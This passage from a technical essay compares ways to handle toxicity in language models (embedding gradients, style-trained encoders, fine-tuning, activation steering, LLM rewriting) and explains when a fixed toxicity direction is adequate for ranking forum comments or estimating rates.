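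Something similar is possible in an encoder without prompts. The gradient of a non-linear toxicity classifier gives a direction for each embedding, and moving the embedding in that direction lowers the classifier's score. But this doesn't prevent damage to the content, because the score doesn't depend on whether the message stays the same.

### Retraining or rewriting

Training an encoder on style changes the embedding space itself, which made StyleDistance twice as good as BERT-large at matching styles. But style-trained encoders are poorly suited to rewriting on their own, because they are trained to discard the content that a rewrite has to keep. Training one also requires examples in which style and topic vary independently, and these are scarce for toxicity.

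Fine-tuning an encoder on toxicity labels is the usual choice for classification, and it works even if the pretrained encoder has no toxicity direction. It needs labelled data and more computation, and the decision boundary it learns still reflects the annotators and topics of the training corpus.

In generators, steering can reduce toxicity more than fine-tuning does. Instruction tuning lowered the clean OLMo model's toxicity on ToxiGen only from 41.4 to 39.3, and training on preferences lowered it to 38.9, compared with 19.8 for strong steering. Both fine-tuning methods used general-purpose data, so targeted fine-tuning might do better. Strong steering also increased prediction loss more.

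Finally, a model can rewrite the text directly, without a toxicity vector. DeStein depends on such rewriting, because GPT-4 wrote the neutral halves of its pairs. Unlike a fixed vector, a rewriting model can choose a different neutral version for each text and take the conversation into account. But it must generate a full rewrite of every text. It can also distort the message, as GPT-3.5 did with the zombie joke, so someone still has to compare the rewrites with the originals.

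### When a fixed direction is good enough

A fixed direction is often adequate for ranking comments by toxicity within one forum. If moderators can read 500 comments a day, they need the worst ones near the top, and the threshold and the exact differences between scores don't matter. In the opening example, forum A's direction put forum B's comments in the right order even though its threshold failed there. A direction that mainly detects explicit insults is useful for ranking if moderators have another way to find implicit abuse.

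It can also be enough for steering a generator, since developers can test the output and adjust the strength. LEACE can hide an attribute from linear classifiers without a constant offset, because it only has to make the class averages equal.

Automatic deletion of comments is harder to justify, because each error affects a particular person and the errors may be concentrated in one dialect. Comparing toxicity between communities requires labelled samples from each, which are used to estimate how often the score is wrong there and correct the counts. In the example of the two forums, the score flags 80% of toxic comments, 20% of neutral ones and 23% of all comments in the second forum, so the true rate is $(0.23-0.20)/(0.80-0.20) = 5\%$.
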